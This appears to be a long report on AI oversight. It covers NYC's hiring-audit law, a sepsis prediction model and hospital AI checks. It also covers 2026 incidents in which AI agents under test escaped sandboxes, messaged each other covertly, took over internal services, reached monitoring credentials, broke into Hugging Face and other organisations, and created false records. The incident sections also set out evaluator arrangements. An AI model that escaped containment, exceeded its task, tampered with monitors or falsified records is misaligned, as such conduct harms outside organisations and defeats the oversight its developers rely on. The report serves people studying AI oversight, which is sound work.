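The students acted like determined job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, but they didn't submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything, and the replies turned up two more audit reports.

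| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Even trained students found the search hard, and they often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports.

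These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and some of them are lawful:

| Possible reason | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such software | No |
| It uses the software but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its use | Only if the decision is wrong |
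| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes |
| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | No, but it still has to post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies. Two employers could use identical software, and the law might cover only the one that gives the score more weight. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing document proves neither compliance nor a breach.

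It also makes the compliance rate impossible to calculate. If the law covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, all of them met that requirement, but if it covered 200 of the 391, only 9% did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City to comply.

The sample leans towards employers that hire graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect. A later, wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) still found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one.

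### Why the published results look good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* collected, only nine were below 0.8. This may be because most hiring software treats the measured groups fairly evenly, or because employers publish good results and keep bad ones private.

Some evidence suggests selective publication. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, though it may have stopped using the software in New York.

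Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The total could be higher because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert. But publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more than the fine. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were weighing these costs.

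### A regulator that waits for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Complaints therefore serve as the monitor, and they probably catch only a small share of violations, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether software scored the application or how much the score counted. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication.

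In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

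The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department caught at most 6% of the problems.

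DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations. As with the retailer's outdated list of withdrawn products, a procedure existed but staff didn't follow it. The Comptroller found the problem by examining cases the department had already cleared.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software.

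But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some. Because most test complaints were misdirected, its lack of evidence is weak reassurance.

Both accounts of the review come from firms that sell advice or audits to employers and so benefit if employers fear stricter enforcement. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the department no power to start investigations, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement.

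The department has gained resources since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026, the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has also warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. The new division could recheck the published audits, but the department would have to look beyond complaints to find employers that have posted nothing.

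### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Here the model is the system that needs oversight, but it also raises alerts, so recall and precision apply to it as they do to a monitor.

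The best-known outside check took place at the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of them had sepsis:

recall = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%

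precision = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Staff had already treated many of those 843 patients. Only 183 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert might have helped about one flagged patient in 38. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below its advertised performance.

Epic objected that it expected customers to tune the model to their own hospital, and the researchers had not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that checks elsewhere gave results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's result, good or bad.

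One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A model that uses those orders can look accurate when tested on old records, but it may flag only patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the old fixed-weight formula with a collection of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own patients. It also adopted the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

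In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested an updated sepsis model at four US health systems, using 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. Each system first trained the model on its own records. The updated model sent live alerts while the old version ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

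They set the threshold at each site so that recall was 60%. At that level, the old version's precision ranged from 7% to 14%, and the new version's from 13% to 26%. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, but its results still varied:

| Measure for the new version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
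| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that the study excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own check. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the Michigan study. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, partly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

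Epic says the model's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. That is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital also needs to know what share of all its sepsis patients the model will flag in time. The last row gives that share, calculated by multiplying 60% by the proportion of cases that remained in the study. A hospital could raise it by doing blood tests sooner, without changing the model.

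Staff would still face many false alarms. They would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it wouldn't make the rest more accurate.

The study's labels also depended partly on what doctors did. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and taken a sample to test for infection. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore make its own prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at every site, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not appear as a missed case.

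Adoption of the improved version has been slow. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many hospitals check their AI?

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a national study in which 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. These checks were more common at hospitals with more money and less common at rural hospitals and those in deprived areas, although the patients there may differ most from the patients whose records were used to train the models.

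*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

The percentages don't show how good the checks were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a national survey that asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI models they had evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias, and monitored after introduction, in each case using local data. The researchers then recorded whether each hospital had done each of these for most or all of its models. A hospital that reviewed its models once could therefore give the same answer as one that tracks them every day.

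The review also includes two examples of how a single figure can hide variation in performance. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 had an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. An automated voice system that questioned patients completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment.

For the sepsis model, a hospital could combine live monitoring with scheduled reviews. Software could track daily how many patients the model flags, how many have no blood count in the first hour, and how long staff take to respond. These figures don't measure recall, because the hospital may not confirm who had sepsis until days later. Every three months, reviewers could compare the scores with the final diagnoses and read a random sample of records from patients the model didn't flag, which would also let them find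 cases that doctors had missed. If the daily figures suddenly changed, the hospital could bring the review forward.

This plan is based on faults researchers found in the model, but no trial has shown that it saves lives. The survey percentages can't show whether it does, because they measure activities, not patient outcomes.

### What the evidence can show about cause

None of these studies compared monitoring alone, audits alone and a combination of the two. Each one answers a narrower question:

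| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | Few employers in the sample posted audits | Whether the law reduced discrimination |
| The Comptroller's review | The department missed potential violations in cases it had examined | How many employers broke the law, or whether applicants suffered |
| The 2021 sepsis study | The first model missed most cases at one hospital | Whether regular audits would have led to earlier repairs |
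| The 2026 sepsis study | The new model predicted sepsis better than the old one at four health systems | Whether the new model or the hospitals' oversight reduced deaths |
| Hospital surveys | Many hospitals reported no local checks | Whether checks make patients safer |

Employers did not have to publish impact ratios before the law took effect, and afterwards they could withhold bad ones. A yearly rise in the published ratios could therefore reflect either fairer software or more selective publication.

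Differences in hospitals' wealth are likely to distort comparisons between those that monitor their AI and those that don't. If a survey found that fewer patients died of sepsis in hospitals with monitoring, those hospitals may also be able to afford more nurses and faster laboratories, so their patients might have done just as well without it.

A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning hospitals to one of four groups: the usual arrangements, live monitoring, scheduled audits, or both. The Gujarat pollution experiment shows that researchers can randomise audit rules across hundreds of organisations. The group with both is essential because monitoring and audits might achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, or they might find the same faults.

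The trial would also need to measure failures the same way at every hospital, because a hospital with better oversight would find more of its model's mistakes and so appear to have more failures. An outside team could avoid this bias by reviewing a random sample of patient records from each hospital without knowing which group the hospital was in. The team could then compare how long faults lasted before staff fixed them and how many patients received treatment late.

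## What have incidents and outside reviews at AI developers shown?

Nobody has run such a trial at an AI developer either, but in 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI also published a timeline of its monitors' alerts and what its staff did after them.

The break-ins described here all happened during tests. Developers turn off some safeguards for such tests, so the incidents can't show how often a deployed product's monitor would miss similar behaviour. They are better evidence of how people respond to an alert.

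### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran many agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The test involved two models, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards.

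Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

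| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service | OpenAI doesn't notice at first |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | A security monitor raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but let the test continue |
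| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the shared service crash | A monitor raises an alert, and staff find that agents have taken control of the service and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
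| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's own systems | A security monitor raises an alert, and staff investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | |

OpenAI asked whether it was a victim several days before it learned that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI says it put the question to Hugging Face on 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

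The monitors raised three important alerts, and all pointed to real misbehaviour. The first came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. Staff investigated and found that the agents were using the shared service to message each other, but decided that the test could continue. That decision may have been harder because this was a hacking test, where scanning a network can look like part of the task.

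The information also failed to reach the right people. When staff repaired the shared service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

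None of the three alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI staff discovered the link only because they found the stolen credentials, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems, and seven since Hugging Face shut them out.

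After an attack on Hugging Face, its security team tried to use advanced AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. According to The Record, the models' safety filters, which were designed to stop attackers, blocked the work.

The agents also reached part of OpenAI's monitoring equipment. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. An operator that leaves such credentials within its agents' reach risks losing control of both the monitor and the system. An October post in METR's *Updates* argues that developers should protect tools for observing AI systems as critical security infrastructure.

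### Would a better monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitor reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Before the attack, OpenAI had used such monitors mainly on its employees' AI coding tools, and less on research.

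The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the agents had done. The estimate also covers only the alert. The alert of 27 June gave staff two weeks' warning but didn't prevent the attack.

OpenAI has therefore also changed how its staff respond to alerts. Under the new rules, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert, similar to the retailer's automatic transfer of safety questions to staff.

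OpenAI's deployed coding tool has a feature in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. But the company was testing its own safeguard on an incident it already understood, so the result provides little evidence about what share of dangerous actions the feature would catch in new kinds of attack.

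### What the logs showed afterwards

OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs that had produced the research prototype. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply during training. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have shown no drift. If the retailer counted all rule violations together, it could similarly miss a shift from rude replies to fire-hazard advice.

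OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two employees of METR, a US non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 full transcripts.

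The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and joined anyway. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim about its new monitor, because a monitor that reads such reasoning might detect the problem.

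In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had created false records, all on a small scale. A hash chain wouldn't reveal these, because it protects entries only after the software has written them. An auditor would need a second record that the agents couldn't access.

The investigation had several limits:

- **Scope:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower period of 7 to 13 July.
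- **Volume:** the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
- **Time:** only on the third visit did the investigators learn that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was part of an agent's name.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

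The scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes. The outside reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did but had no mandate to judge how the company had handled the warnings. For a study of oversight, this is the larger gap, because staff had already received a correct alert in June.

METR did not accept payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

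According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would require being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data could show whether training had encouraged the behaviour, but the scope OpenAI set did not cover the models' earlier incidents in training.

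### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that there were three organisations and that the faulty tests dated back to April. At least three months passed between the first of those tests and Anthropic's disclosure. The models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

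In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post about its incidents from late August, Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in its models' behaviour. The models talked themselves into convenient conclusions (motivated reasoning) and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said it planned its own analysis and an independent review by METR. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release.

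These cases suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company, but they can't show how common it is, because developers decide which tests they check for signs of a breach. A company that checks more thoroughly will probably have more incidents to disclose.

### A periodic review of four companies

METR had reviewed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally before any of these disclosures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR designed the process to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for a new model.

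The review had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for their information rather than their approval.

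METR says earlier arrangements had required it to submit some reports for approval, so the last step was an improvement. But the companies kept a lot of control. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A report produced under these rules would tell customers little about the particular company they use.

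METR's main question was whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned another review for late 2026.

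Separate three-week tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of which informed the report, both found previously unknown weaknesses.

The attack on Hugging Face began less than four months after the review period ended. METR's warning was broadly right, because the agents organised a large operation without permission. The attack didn't quite match the event METR had described, since OpenAI had started the agents itself. OpenAI's staff could not have used the warning to decide what to do on 27 June, and a review that ended in March could not have covered a later model or test.

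Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a company in public. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with nearly the access of an employee. This role falls between live monitoring and a periodic audit. Embedded evaluators can follow a problem as it develops, which a yearly auditor can't, but because they are people reading evidence, they can't block a dangerous action within seconds. If the retailer had an embedded evaluator, that person might attend the meeting where staff decide whether a cluster of toaster alerts matters.

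According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

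Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, has made three arguments for bringing outsiders this close:

- **Secrecy:** a developer may be unable to publish the evidence that its model is safe. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible.
- **Expertise:** developers know far more about their own training runs, but looking for a model that secretly works against them takes different skills. An outside group can build up those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo accepts that this works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.
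- **Evaluation awareness:** a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it does such work. The first argument also requires readers to trust the evaluator instead of the evidence, so evaluators' terms of work matter a lot.

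### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups for its "first phase of embedded assessments". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and Apollo's description of its own terms.

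| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, with other groups in narrower roles | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company computers, office space, and internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | What each assessment needs, such as versions of a model from training, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
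| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | An agreed scope for each group, such as a single training run for METR's first assessment |
| Duration | No reported end date | Four months for Apollo |
| Funding | METR uses its own money | METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
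| Power to stop work | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic gives outside evaluators an employee's access with listed exceptions, while OpenAI gives them what they need to answer a particular question. The difference matters most for problems that nobody expected. METR employees at Anthropic could come across such a problem in an internal discussion, but a group assigned to one training run at OpenAI might never see it.

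OpenAI's approach makes the criteria clearer. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Assessing the last two comes close to testing the monitor. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to have METR assess its monitors.

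Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

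Reportedly, neither company has given evaluators the power to halt a training run or release. Evaluators can warn staff and publish their findings, so their influence depends heavily on how freely they can do both.

### Disputes over the evaluators

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI instead presented its programme as meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

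Critics have also questioned the number of staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of experience.

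A rough calculation supports him. If six people spent four months reading transcripts of AI agents at work full time, at two hours per transcript, they would finish about 2,000. If they chose the transcripts at random and found no misbehaviour, it could still occur in up to 0.15% of runs under the 3/*n* rule, or 75 out of 50,000. They could do better by choosing transcripts where misbehaviour is likely, but they would then rely partly on the developer's monitors to identify them. Anthropic responds that it expects developers to work with several evaluators at once.

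The dispute about commercial ties centres on Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Tom's Guide adds that the two companies already had a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

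Anthropic defended paying Accenture by saying that the work was urgent, and said that funding should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. But by October, it was listing four conditions for evaluators of advanced models: economic independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Accenture does not seem to meet the first condition.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with developers to do its work. Bank examiners don't depend on good relations in this way because they have a legal right of entry.

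The last dispute is about who controls what evaluators publish. Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control because they feared the findings might leak trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open. The fear has some basis, since details about training can matter both to a competitor and to someone judging the risk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between developers and evaluators as lopsided without a common set of rules.

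METR proposed its own rules the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms partly meet the last request, because METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also means Apollo might never publish an employee's account of an ignored alert unless a document supports it.

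Employees may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the employees' account, says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't easily determine who is right, but if staff believe the two employees, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

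### Results published since

Apollo's four months would end around March 2027 if its team started when OpenAI announced the programme. METR has already published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had done such reviews before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

METR's later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a better example of what deep access can produce. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate drew partly on internal models that the public can't use, so an outsider without access could not have made it.

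METR also disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Because of this disclosure, readers know that important evidence is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning.

If the estimate is right, findings about a model may also go out of date sooner. In the retailer's cost model, doubling the rate of new faults shortens the best interval between audits from 4.2 months to 3. Nobody has measured whether faults in AI systems become more frequent as development speeds up.

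## What do monitoring and audits cost?

At a hypothetical price of $50,000 per audit, moving from one audit every 4.2 months to one every 3 months raises the retailer's yearly bill from about $140,000 to $200,000. To replace that price with a realistic one, the retailer has to know what makes oversight expensive.

Monitoring costs grow with traffic, because software has to read every conversation and people have to read every alert. An audit's cost depends more on how complicated the system is, how much access the auditor needs and how often the system changes. If an auditor finds no violations in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, that supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, whether the assistant had one million or two million conversations that month. The same rate would still mean twice as many dangerous replies at two million conversations.

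### Reviewers' time

The retailer's monitor raises 10,890 alerts a month. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the work takes

10,890 × 3 / 60 ≈ 545 hours

At 160 working hours a month, that is 3.4 full-time reviewers. All the retailer's figures here are hypothetical, but they show how strongly the alert threshold affects the bill:

| Threshold | Alerts | Reviewer hours a month | Full-time reviewers | Violations found | Extra time per extra violation |
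|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 25 | 0.2 | 400 | 4 minutes |
| High | 1,699 | 85 | 0.5 | 700 | 12 minutes |
| Medium | 10,890 | 545 | 3.4 | 900 | 2.3 hours |
| Low | 50,920 | 2,546 | 15.9 | 970 | 29 hours |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Lowering the threshold from "medium" to "low" finds 70 more violations, but each extra one takes 29 hours of reading to find. The retailer would probably prevent more harm by spending that time on keeping its list of withdrawn products up to date.

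Responding to alerts quickly costs more than the table shows. A month has about 730 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 4.6 full-time people, even if the alerts fill only 25 of those hours. A retailer that can't afford this could have software hold back flagged replies overnight.

### Computing

Suppose a cheap screen reads every conversation and adds 1% to the cost of running the assistant. It passes 5% of conversations to a second check, which costs 50% as much as running the assistant on them. The total is

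1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

Running the second check on everything would add 50%.

The saving depends on how well the screen separates suspicious conversations from ordinary ones. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a two-stage system for a different task, finding overlays on web pages. When the first stage caught every overlay, it passed 98.9% of the pages to the second stage. When it passed on only half the pages, it missed about a third of the overlays. If the retailer's screen passed on 98.9% of conversations, the total would be 50.5%, slightly more than with no screen.

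An operator can choose how many uncertain cases to send for a second check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested classifiers that run on ordinary processors and send uncertain cases to a stage that needs more computation. On four test sets, widening the range that counts as uncertain changed F1 by only a few thousandths, even though the extra checks should reduce misses. On a fifth, which covered toxic language, the wider range sent most cases to the last stage and lengthened processing from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The retailer should try several settings on its own conversations before paying for more second checks.

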